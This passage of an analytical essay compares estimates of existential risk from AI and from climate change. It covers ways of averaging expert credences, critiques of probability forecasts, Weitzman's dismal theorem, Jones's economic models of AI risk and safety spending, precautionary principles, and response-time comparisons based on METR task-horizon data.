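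The mean depends too heavily on the most alarming view. If the person moved half of the credence in that view to the sceptical one, the average would fall from 4.3 to about 2.3 percent. If the sceptics instead lowered their figure from 0.01 percent to one in a billion, the average would hardly change. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much credence the alarming view deserves.

Forecasters often use a different average. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, reports the probability from the best model where it has one, and otherwise combines its members' judgements using the geometric mean of the odds. Compared with the ordinary mean, this gives less influence to very high answers and more to answers close to zero. With the inputs in the table, the geometric mean gives about 0.15 percent. Commenters on Bates's essay *dissolving ai risk* disagreed about which average to use. The geometric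 mean makes sense for combining several people's noisy guesses at the same quantity, but when one person divides credence among views of which only one can be true, the laws of probability require the ordinary mean.

A comparison of two hazards should use the same kind of average for both. In the invented examples, AI is ten times as dangerous as climate change if both figures are medians, and about 83 times as dangerous if both are means. Comparing the mean for AI with the favoured figure for climate change would make AI look more than 4,000 times as dangerous.

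### A probability and the evidence behind it

A casino can build a machine that pays out 4.3 percent of the time and test it a million times. The average in the table is also 4.3 percent, but it rests on much less evidence, so one good experiment might change it to 0.01 percent or 20 percent.

Lohn (2026) proposes that analysts report this difference in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, based on those three faces. But only one of the six faces definitely has a star, so the evidence for a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. As many as four faces could have one, if all three unseen faces do, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, and the gap between Belief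 and Plausibility measures ignorance about the die.

He proposes that experts divide their judgement of a catastrophe into certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. The probability is then C / (C + N). An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance gives a probability of 25 percent. So does one with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, who knows almost nothing. If the second expert learned enough to raise C to 0.002, the probability would rise to 40 percent.

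Lohn thinks ignorance dominates the question of AI catastrophe. It also dominates the indirect climate route, where researchers know little about what happens after a collapse. But there is substantial evidence against the direct climate route, so its value for N is large.

He acknowledges that his method has its own problems. Experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities, and different ways of combining their answers give different results. If two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe and assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent. If they instead assign the rest to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is only 3 or 4 percent, depending on the combination rule.

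Thin evidence is a poor reason to discount a risk when someone has to make a single choice that can't wait. A bet with an estimated 4.3 percent chance of paying is worth the same whether it is on the casino's machine, where the odds are known, or on an untested coin. But thin evidence should affect whether to investigate first and whether to prefer a reversible policy. No study would change the casino's figure, but research showing which row of the table is right could be very valuable. A commenter on a newsletter by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested starting with the decision and working out how high the risk would have to be to change it. For example, if a safety test is worth its cost at any risk above 0.1 percent, it is worth running whether the true risk is 1 percent or 20 percent.

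### Whether the numbers are fit for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these probabilities at all. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar cases, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. Another is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroid impacts occur because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics, but no such theory covers technology and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

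The objection to such forecasts is political, and doesn't apply to their use in research or as an aid to companies. On this view, a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them reasons they could be expected to accept. A guess isn't such a reason, especially when the guesses differ by orders of magnitude.

They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters for exaggerating small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

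Those totals depend on scoring every forecast together. An examiner who looked only at the events to which the second forecaster gave 1 percent would find the exaggeration much sooner. Among 2,000 such events, she would expect 20 to happen and see about 10. So an examiner can detect exaggeration of small risks when similar events recur. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can run this check on forecasts of human extinction, and that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to them.

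Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful even for unique events. They let us hold people to account for their predictions about AI progress, and they can complement other tools such as scenario planning. Forecasts of AI progress can be checked within a few years, but accuracy in them is only indirect evidence of skill at estimating the risk of extinction.

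*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a more practical case, using the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Officials often have to use rough and contested judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay applied their doubt to their own argument. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could know this. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also help if it is high.

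Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. This is a reasonable principle for limiting government power, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is. If their argument succeeds, it justifies leaving the AI row of Ord's table blank, but not entering a number smaller than the climate figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would also rule out many of the climate estimates. Climate change has never caused human extinction, so there are no past cases to count. Physical theory covers the runaway greenhouse and the limits of human survival in humid heat almost as well as it covers asteroids, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept low estimates for those. But we have no theory of how often a drought leads to nuclear war or how often survivors fail to rebuild. Halstead's 1 in 100,000 for the indirect route and Ord's 1 in 1,000 for climate change as a whole are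 therefore largely the kind of judgement they reject. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* similarly concludes that, for hazards in general, data are mostly unreliable in the extreme range that matters for extinction.

Another of the essay's readers pointed out that climate estimates have an advantage, because scientists can describe a world without climate policy and compare it with one that cuts emissions. AI estimates have no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. It is therefore hard to imagine the world that an estimate of AI risk "without safety work" describes.

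Someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can still support strong climate policy, because the measured deaths and damage justify it without any estimate of extinction risk. But they can't dismiss the AI probability as a guess and then claim that climate change is more likely to cause extinction.

### Pascal's mugging and very small probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how people use the numbers. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss because it prevents all future lives, even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. In Bostrom's version, Pascal's mugging, a mugger promises his victim an enormous reward in return for money now. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make paying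 look like a good bet.

Hiller reviews the responses to Pascal's mugging in *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality*. Some philosophers, including Petra Kosonen and Bradley Monton, argue that people may rationally ignore sufficiently tiny probabilities. Regulators already do something similar when they allow some foods that might raise the risk of cancer by a minuscule amount. Balfour applies the mugging to existential risk and concludes that we should abandon standard expected-value reasoning because it would require ridiculous efforts to prevent extinction.

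Ignoring small probabilities is a problem because the result depends on how one divides up the risks. Suppose a government disregards any risk below 1 in 10,000. Someone could split Ord's 1 in 10 for AI into 2,000 scenarios with a probability of 1 in 20,000 each, and the government would ignore them all. The period matters too, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century is about 1 in 100,000 per year. Hiller gives the example of a driver who thinks that the emissions from one long trip across the United States matter but that those from short trips don't. The driver could then dismiss the emissions from the whole drive by treating it as a series of short trips between towns.

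Hiller thinks people may use rules of thumb that leave out some small risks, because they have limited time and can't weigh every one. But he doesn't think a risk's smallness alone justifies ignoring it, and he denies that individuals may generally ignore the risks from their own emissions.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that Pascal's mugging is a poor objection to most arguments about AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. A 4 percent chance of catastrophe, or even 1 in 2,000, is worrying without counting trillions of future lives. The objection does apply to someone who puts the AI risk at one in a billion and still wants to prioritize it over everything else. But a rule against small probabilities would do little to support the charge that AI ranks too high, because Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 for climate change would be among the first of the disputed estimates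 to be excluded.

### RAND's separate columns

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of six global hazards, including AI and climate change. Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues at RAND carried it out in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). Their summary table lists the likelihood of each hazard and the quality of the evidence in separate columns.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence |
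|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions about safety and use | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |
| Climate change | 2 °C of warming likely; more than 4 °C less than 1% | Observed ecological changes and robust near-term temperature predictions, but more uncertainty in later decades and about tipping points |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to more than 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less predictable |
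| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear evidence that such eruptions occur, but limited understanding of when, where and with what global effects |

The critics are right that climate change rates far better than AI in the last column. But the climate likelihoods refer to levels of warming, not to extinction, and Willis and colleagues don't consider 2 °C a global catastrophe. In *global existential risks*, an AEI commentary on the assessment, Pielke stresses that the assessment does not identify climate change as an existential risk. The summary table mentions human extinction only for asteroids or comets and nuclear war. The worst outcome it lists for AI is human disempowerment.

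Willis and colleagues described how each disaster might unfold and where people could intervene, rather than ranking the hazards by probability. The evidence for several hazards was too sparse to rank them, and the underlying processes differed so much that comparing probabilities would have been more misleading than informative. Their descriptions show governments which parts of each causal chain they understand least, but can't settle whether Ord's hundredfold gap is right.

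They also warn against reading a weak evidence rating as a low risk, because low confidence means that further research could easily change the assessment. They have low confidence in the steps by which any of the six hazards might lead to the collapse of civilisation or to extinction, so climate change and AI get the same rating on this point.

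## Fat tails and precaution applied to both risks

Poor evidence about a hazard can be a reason to do more about it. The best-known argument for this comes from climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman showed that if people have little data about the worst outcomes, and no firm limit on how bad those can be, the expected loss may be infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem. There is even less data on the worst outcomes from AI, so the theorem might seem to apply more strongly there.

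### How the dismal theorem works

Weitzman began with climate sensitivity. A simple formula explains why high values are hard to rule out:

S = 1.2 / (1 − g)

Climate sensitivity in °C is S = 1.2/(1 − g), where 1.2 is the part due to carbon dioxide alone and g is the share of the total that comes from feedbacks such as extra water vapour. If g is 0.6, S is 3 °C. At 0.8 it is 6 °C, and at 0.9 it is 12 °C. A small error in g changes S far more when g is high, so S has a long upper tail even if scientists are equally likely to overestimate and underestimate g.

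Weitzman averaged 22 studies and got a 5 percent chance that climate sensitivity (S) exceeds 7 °C and roughly a 1 percent chance that it exceeds 10 °C. He then added 0.067 to the feedback gain (g) to account for the greenhouse gases that warming would release from soils and permafrost. After rounding, he had a 5 percent chance of more than 10 °C of eventual warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C. He described these figures as "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

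The next step is to put a value on the damage. Let C be average consumption about two centuries from now, after climate damage, as a multiple of today's. Economists often measure how well off people are with the function

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1 − η)

where U is utility and η (eta) is the degree of risk aversion. If η is 2, one more unit of consumption is worth 1/C², so every time consumption halves, an extra unit becomes four times as valuable. Weitzman asked how much people today should give up to provide one certain extra unit in the future. The answer is

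E[M] = β × E[C^−η]

where M is the value of that unit in one possible future, E is the average over all of them, and β (beta) is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future.

Suppose the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known mean μ (mu) and a known spread s. Then E[M] is finite:

E[M] = β × exp(−ημ + ½η²s²)

But nobody knows s, so people have to estimate it from n observations and their prior beliefs. Weitzman represented those beliefs by giving each value of s an initial weight proportional to s^−k, so a larger k means more initial confidence that s is small. Averaging over all possible values of s turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has fat tails. Far from the centre, its density falls only as 1/distance^(n+k), while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially. However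 large n is, that growth eventually outpaces the fall in density, so E[M] is infinite.

In the invented example below, η is 2, both distributions centre on no change in consumption, and one unit of spread is one halving of consumption. The fat-tailed distribution is a Student-t with four degrees of freedom, which corresponds to having very little data.

| Fall in consumption | Value of an extra unit | Thin tail: chance of falling this far | Chance × value | Fat tail: chance of falling this far | Chance × value |
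|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 halvings (25% left) | 16 | 1 in 44 | 0.36 | 1 in 17 | 0.93 |
| 5 halvings (3% left) | 1,024 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.0003 | 1 in 270 | 3.8 |
| 10 halvings (0.1% left) | 1 million | 1 in 10²³ | about 0 | 1 in 3,600 | 295 |
| 20 halvings (0.0001% left) | 1.1 trillion | less than 1 in 10⁸⁸ | about 0 | 1 in 54,000 | 20 million |

Each product is a lower bound on how much outcomes at least that bad add to the average. An economist can safely stop after a few halvings with the thin tail, but with the fat tail the outcomes she leaves out matter more than all the ones she includes.

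To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumed that consumption can't fall below a floor, D (for "death"). He derived D from λ (lambda), the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower probability of its own destruction. If η is 2, D = 1/(1 + λ). Studies of how individuals trade money against the risk of dying suggest a λ of about 100, which puts the floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption. Weitzman presumed that λ for civilisation was much higher, and also tried 1,000. The floor makes the loss finite, but E[M] increases without limit as λ increases, so the size of the loss depends on a value nobody knows.

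### When the theorem fails

William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, quickly replied with *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of distribution is important but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. It requires a particular attitude to risk as well as a fat tail. When η is above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so a person with this utility function would give up nearly everything to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin, which nobody does.

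Robert Pindyck made a similar objection in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*. He argued that an extra unit of consumption can't have unlimited value, and that once economists cap that value, the infinite result disappears even if the tail is fat. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. In the table's example, suppose the value of an extra unit never exceeds 16. A thin-tailed distribution with twice the spread gives a 16 percent chance of losing at least three-quarters of consumption, compared with 6 percent for the fat-tailed one. Under the cap, this large chance of a moderate disaster matters more than the tiny chance of an extreme one.

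The economist Antony Millner found that some ways of adding up people's welfare can count a catastrophe as infinitely bad for society, even when limits on individual utility keep each person's loss finite. He thought the usual welfare functions were poorly suited to disasters that change the size of the population, and proposed one that gives catastrophes less influence. This problem arises for any extinction risk, including AI.

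Learning can also weaken the theorem. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, Nordhaus later argued that the right response depends partly on whether society can use new knowledge to prevent the disaster. Weitzman, who had also considered this, thought people had more chance to learn and change course with climate change than with risks such as biotechnology, but worried that the climate would keep responding to past emissions for centuries. The climate scientist Gerard Roe and a co-author, whose abstract appears on Stand-Up Economist, pointed out that the ocean takes up heat very slowly and that high climate sensitivities take a long time to show their full effect. The importance of the tail therefore depends on how economic growth, warming and damage unfold over time.

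In his answer to critics, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular form he had given them. That was a sensible retreat, because the infinity in his result depends on a utility function that few people would defend at its extremes. But an analyst who cuts off a fat tail at an arbitrary point may still leave out most of the expected loss.

The IPCC later narrowed its estimate of climate sensitivity, which removed much of the tail Weitzman started with. He gave sensitivity a 5 percent chance of exceeding 7 °C, and the IPCC's later estimate lowers that threshold to 5 °C. With his allowance for soils and permafrost, the threshold falls from 11.5 °C to 6.9 °C. The distribution may still have a fat tail, but extreme values are now much less likely. More data would have the same effect in the invented example. If they raise the degrees of freedom from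 four to ten, the chance of ten halvings falls from 1 in 3,600 to about 1 in 1.3 million, and the product falls from 295 to 0.8. This removes most of the problem if there is a cap at ten halvings, but without a cap the average is still infinite, since the product is still about 1,200 at twenty halvings.

Weitzman argued in 2009 that even a firm upper limit on temperature would leave the worst-case losses uncertain, because nobody knows how much damage extreme heat would do. Economists usually multiplied consumption by 1/(1 + aT²), where T is the warming and a is a small constant, mainly because they were used to that formula. He preferred exp(−aT²). If both formulas are set to give a 2 percent loss of consumption at 2.5 °C, the usual one gives losses of 25 percent at 10 °C and 57 percent at 20 °C, while his gives 28 and 73 percent. He admitted that nobody could prove which formula was better.

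### What would play the part of climate sensitivity for AI

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen hazards whose worst case might be comparable to that of climate change. He considered climate change the most worrying because people had so little knowledge with which to limit their estimates of the risk. Astronomers, by contrast, know a lot about asteroid orbits and past impacts. There is also a fair amount of prior knowledge about genetically modified crops, because countless mutations have already occurred through evolution and it seems unlikely that genes chosen by farmers would take over in the wild. Weitzman did not say how computers compared. But by his test AI should worry people at least as much as climate change, because nobody has observed machines that surpass humans at almost everything, and nothing similar has happened in nature.

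For AI, the counterpart of climate sensitivity would be a number that converts something measurable, such as computing power, into something that matters, such as how much power AI systems have over people. Part of that number might have the same mathematical form as climate sensitivity. Suppose each improvement in AI helps researchers make a further improvement g times as large. The total improvement is then 1/(1 − g) times the first one, or twice the first if g is 0.5 and ten times if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, progress continues until something else limits it. Thorstad's point that ideas become harder to find is a reason to expect a low g.

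Climate scientists can estimate the strength of climate feedbacks (g) from temperature records, volcanic eruptions and ancient climates. AI researchers can measure how performance on particular tasks improves with computing power, but they have no comparable record of AI systems improving themselves. They have even less evidence about whether greater ability would give AI control over people. The data therefore set no firm upper limit on how capable AI might become, so a fat tail is a reasonable assumption.

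This doesn't make the expected loss from AI larger than that from climate change. A fat tail matters because outcomes can keep getting worse, but consumption can't fall any further once everyone is dead. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it gives an infinite expected loss, even without a fat tail, so AI, climate change and asteroids would all tie. If the loss is finite, the comparison depends on the probability of extinction, which Ord and Halstead were already trying to estimate.

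Weitzman's utility function, with η at 2, also gives the share of consumption, w, that a society should be willing to give up to remove a probability p of a life-ending catastrophe:

w = λp / (1 + λp)

In his example, the risk is 0.5 percent and λ is 1,000, which makes w 83 percent. The table applies the formula to estimates for climate change and AI as if each were a probability of extinction, although Ord's figures also include other permanent losses.

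| Estimate | Probability | w if λ = 100 | w if λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, Halstead's best guess for indirect routes | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| AI, the forum critic of Ord | 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 33% |
| Climate change, Ord | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
| AI, Ord | 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |

Ord's estimate of AI risk is a hundred times his estimate of climate risk, but with the higher λ it justifies only about twice the sacrifice, because people can't give up more than they have. On Ord's figures, someone who values civilisation very highly should therefore be willing to make large sacrifices to remove either risk. These sacrifices assume that the risk is removed completely, which no known policy would do.

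### How much risk and how much spending

AI also offers benefits, and the economist Charles Jones studied how much risk of extinction they could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which became a journal article in 2024, gave death a utility of zero and added a constant ū to the utility function so that being alive is worth something:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η) / (1 − η)

where c is yearly consumption. If η is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become.

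He supposed that AI would raise economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carry a single, immediate chance of killing everyone. With η at 1.01, people should accept a chance of up to 35 percent. With η at 2, the limit falls to 4.9 percent, because the value of extra consumption declines faster as people grow richer. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1 percent. If AI halved the death rate as well as raising growth to 10 percent, the limit would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent, since longer lives and avoided extinction are both measured in years of life.

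If half of the catastrophes in Ord's 1 in 10 left survivors, the extinction risk would be 5 percent, almost exactly Jones's limit for fast growth without longer lives. But the model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, and Jones recognises that many people consider extinction worse. Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the limit. When Jones did this for infinite consumption, the limit fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lives didn't get longer, but rose above 90 percent if they did, because future generations would live longer too.

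Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumed that AI would arrive anyway and asked how much it was worth spending on safety. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. In his main example, the risk of extinction is 1 percent over ten years, half of it avoidable, and the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year. He also ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. None of this is evidence about the size of the risk, because Jones chose the range himself.

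In his model, spending anything is worthwhile only if, approximately,

ξ × T × V > 1

where ξ (xi) is the fraction of the avoidable risk that a year's entire output would remove, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and V is the value of the lives threatened by the avoidable risk, in years of output. In the main example this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3.

Jones says the framework would also suit climate change. If the other values stay the same, a risk of 1 in 1,000 over ten years gives only 0.3, and Ord's climate figure covers a whole century. On these assumptions, extinction risk alone would not justify any spending on climate change, though the model leaves out deaths and damage short of extinction.

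### Facing several catastrophes at once

Jones's calculation covers AI alone, but the value of preventing one catastrophe depends on the others. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example with two catastrophes, each of which will halve future consumption unless people prevent it. If there were only one, people would give up 33 percent of their current and future consumption to prevent it. If the other is also coming, they would give up 40 percent to prevent the first, because they expect to be poorer and each unit of consumption matters more to them. To prevent both, they would give up 60 percent, less than the 80 percent they would give up if the two 40 percent figures could be added.

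If preventing each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption, each is worth preventing on its own, but people should prevent only one. Welfare is −5 if they prevent neither, −4.62 if they prevent one and −4.73 if they prevent both, because after paying for the first, they lose more by giving up further consumption than they gain by preventing the second. Tackling the most serious catastrophe first can also be a mistake. In a case with three catastrophes, the best choice is to prevent the second and third and accept the first, although the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost.

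A ranking by probability, or even by benefit and cost, doesn't show which combination of catastrophes to prevent. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?*, Martin and Pindyck applied their method to seven hazards, which included climate change, viruses and nuclear terrorism but not AI. They found that the best set to prevent depended on people's risk aversion and patience.

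Their result that a second catastrophe makes the first more worth preventing holds only if people survive the second one but are poorer. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to benefit from a cooler climate, so a 10 percent chance of extinction would make later climate benefits worth about 10 percent less.

### Precaution without probabilities

All these calculations require a probability. Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern, economists who criticise Nordhaus's climate models, told The Intercept that some extreme climate events could occur but that people can't act as if they knew the probabilities. Some decision rules don't require probabilities.

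Maximin, the simplest precautionary rule, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of continuing to burn coal is the end of civilisation, and the worst result of replacing it is expensive electricity, maximin favours replacement. Applied to every decision, the rule is absurd, since nobody would cross a road to visit a friend in case they were killed on the way. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited it to cases in which people have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the safe option, and face unacceptable outcomes if they choose otherwise. He also required the threatened outcome to be realistic.

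The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because doing nothing and regulating both carry risks. A ban on nuclear power, for example, may lead to more coal use. He still accepted a narrower form of precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided regulators consider its costs and the new risks it creates. Weitzman had a similar worry about his own theorem. He asked whether a "generalized precautionary principle" would freeze all progress if people took it too literally. He also asked how the dangers of geoengineering compared with those of the warming it was meant to prevent.

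Daniel Steel, who co-wrote the study of climate-driven collapse, offered a partial solution in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argued that a precaution has to pass the same test as the activity it restricts. If a merely conceivable route to catastrophe is enough reason to reject an activity, it is usually enough to reject the precaution too, so the test needs a stricter standard of evidence that distinguishes between them. Among the precautions that would work, people should then choose the one with the smallest drawbacks.

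Replacing coal with solar power passes this test easily, because nobody has seriously described how solar panels could cause human extinction. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet is harder to approve. For AI, testing models before release also passes easily. A long worldwide pause is more debatable, since it could delay defences against engineered pandemics or let developers who ignore it take the lead. If both pausing and continuing could end in extinction, maximin can't be used to choose between them, and people have to go back to asking which is more likely to do so.

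### A consistency test

Anyone who accepts one of these arguments about climate change should also accept it about AI, and vice versa, unless they can identify a relevant difference between the two risks.

| Argument | If accepted for climate change, does it apply to AI? | If accepted for AI, does it apply to climate change? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance about the worst case is a reason for caution | Yes. Even less evidence limits the worst case | Yes for indirect routes; much less for direct ones, which physics limits |
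| Extinction is an infinite loss, so any chance of it outweighs other concerns | Yes | Yes, and to asteroids, so it can't support a ranking |
| Multiply a finite loss by its probability | Yes | Yes, but lower estimates justify less |
| Choose the option with the least bad worst outcome | Yes, if an AI catastrophe is realistic | Yes, if a final collapse is realistic |
| Those who create a hazard must show that it is safe | Yes | Yes |
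| Restrict an activity because of the harm it has already done | Only in proportion to AI's measured harm | Yes, and the measured harm is much greater |

The first row is a problem for critics who call AI risk speculative. Weitzman complained that economists were dismissing the worst climate outcomes as "much too speculative to be taken seriously", and argued that the vague probabilities of these disasters were a reason to give them more attention. Critics who use this argument for climate change can't ignore AI risk just because hard evidence is lacking, and defenders of the ranking who use it for AI can't dismiss *Climate Endgame* just because it gives no probability of extinction.

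Someone who applies every row consistently may still want different measures for the two hazards, because precautions differ in what people must give up. Clean energy provides most of what fossil fuels do, so cutting emissions doesn't mean going without electricity. If advanced AI could halve the death rate, as in Jones's most favourable case, there might be no substitute for it, and each year of delay would mean deaths that it could have prevented.

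## How fast each hazard arrives and how much time is left to respond

Delay is more dangerous when a hazard grows quickly, which gives defenders of the ranking another argument. Warming builds up over decades, so people can see the damage and cut emissions before it becomes fatal. AI systems might go from manageable to uncontrollable within a few years, leaving little time to learn from mistakes. Someone who thinks both hazards would be equally deadly if ignored could therefore still rank AI higher.

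### A simple model

Whether people can stop a hazard depends on how the time they have compares with the time they need. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, a commentary in *Nature*, express this as a ratio:

urgency = τ / T

Here τ (tau) is the time people need to react to an alert, and T is the time left to prevent the bad outcome. If the ratio is above 1, people have lost control, because the response will come too late. For a hazard that grows steadily,

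T = (level at the point of no return − level at detection) / growth per year

If the hazard grows by doubling, T is the number of doublings between the two levels multiplied by the doubling time.

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and was rising by 0.27 °C a decade. At that rate, going from 1.5 to 4 °C would take about 93 years. The paper's range for the rate, 0.2 to 0.4 °C a decade, gives 63 to 125 years. The direct threats to human survival begin well above 4 °C, and going from 1.5 to 8 °C would take about 240 years. A fragile world might collapse at a lower temperature, and warming would reach 3 °C only about 56 years after 1.5 °C.

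Suppose some dangerous AI ability doubles every four months, and people notice the danger ten doublings (an invented figure) before they can no longer stop it. Then T is 40 months.

Doubling also makes a hazard harder to notice early. Warming covers half the distance to 4 °C in the first half of the 93 years, while the AI hazard reaches only 3 percent of its final size in the first half of the 40 months. If people don't take the AI hazard seriously until it reaches an eighth of its final size, they have a year left to respond.

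The table compares these times with the time a response might take. Lenton and his co-authors thought that cutting emissions to net zero would take at least 30 years. Nobody knows how long governments would need to bring AI under control, so the one-year and ten-year figures are invented examples. The first row uses an estimate from IGCC, the project behind Forster's figures, that the remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C was 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide at the start of 2026, or about three years of emissions.

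| Outcome to avoid | Time left (T) | Response time (τ) | τ / T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using up the carbon budget for 1.5 °C | 3 years | 30 years | 10 |
| Warming of 4 °C | 93 years | 30 years | 0.3 |
| Ten AI doublings, with a fast response | 3.3 years | 1 year | 0.3 |
| Ten AI doublings, with a slow response | 3.3 years | 10 years | 3 |

A one-year response to AI would leave as much room for error as a thirty-year response to 4 °C of warming. So AI's speed is a reason to rank it higher only if people can't speed up their response to match. They might be able to, because a handful of companies train the most capable models, while cutting emissions means replacing power stations, vehicles and furnaces all over the world. But a government that needs several years to agree on a law would need about as long to agree on one for AI.

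Lenton and his co-authors measure how serious an emergency is by multiplying urgency by the probability of the outcome and the damage it would do. Doing this with the estimates in Ord's table would count speed twice, because his estimates already allow for the response he expects. If AI moves too fast for that response, his 1 in 10 should already reflect it. Speed may explain why his AI figure is high, but it isn't a reason to raise it further.

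Urgency is also a poor guide to where effort would do the most good. It is 10 for the 1.5 °C budget, which will be exceeded even with realistic emissions cuts, and 0.3 for 4 °C of warming, which the same cuts could still prevent.

### What doubles every four months

The four-month doubling time refers to the length of task AI models can complete, not to how dangerous they are. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling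 time as four months. At seven months each, ten doublings would take nearly six years.

By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of METR's tests. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Ten doublings from 16 hours would bring the time horizon to about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work. No one has tested a model on tasks anywhere near that long, and no one knows what time horizon a system would need to take control of anything, which would also require a motive and an opportunity.

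METR cautions that a model with a two-hour horizon can't do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are those of someone new to the project.

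Some doublings of the AI time horizon are harder than others. William Fithian reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the trend look less impressive, but not the recent progress, because the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

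Technology writer Ramez Naam raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts based on METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. A few months of data from one company are weak evidence for a long-run trend, but they do come from real research. If each doubling in task length on such work took a year, ten doublings would take a decade, and even the slow response in the table would arrive just in time.

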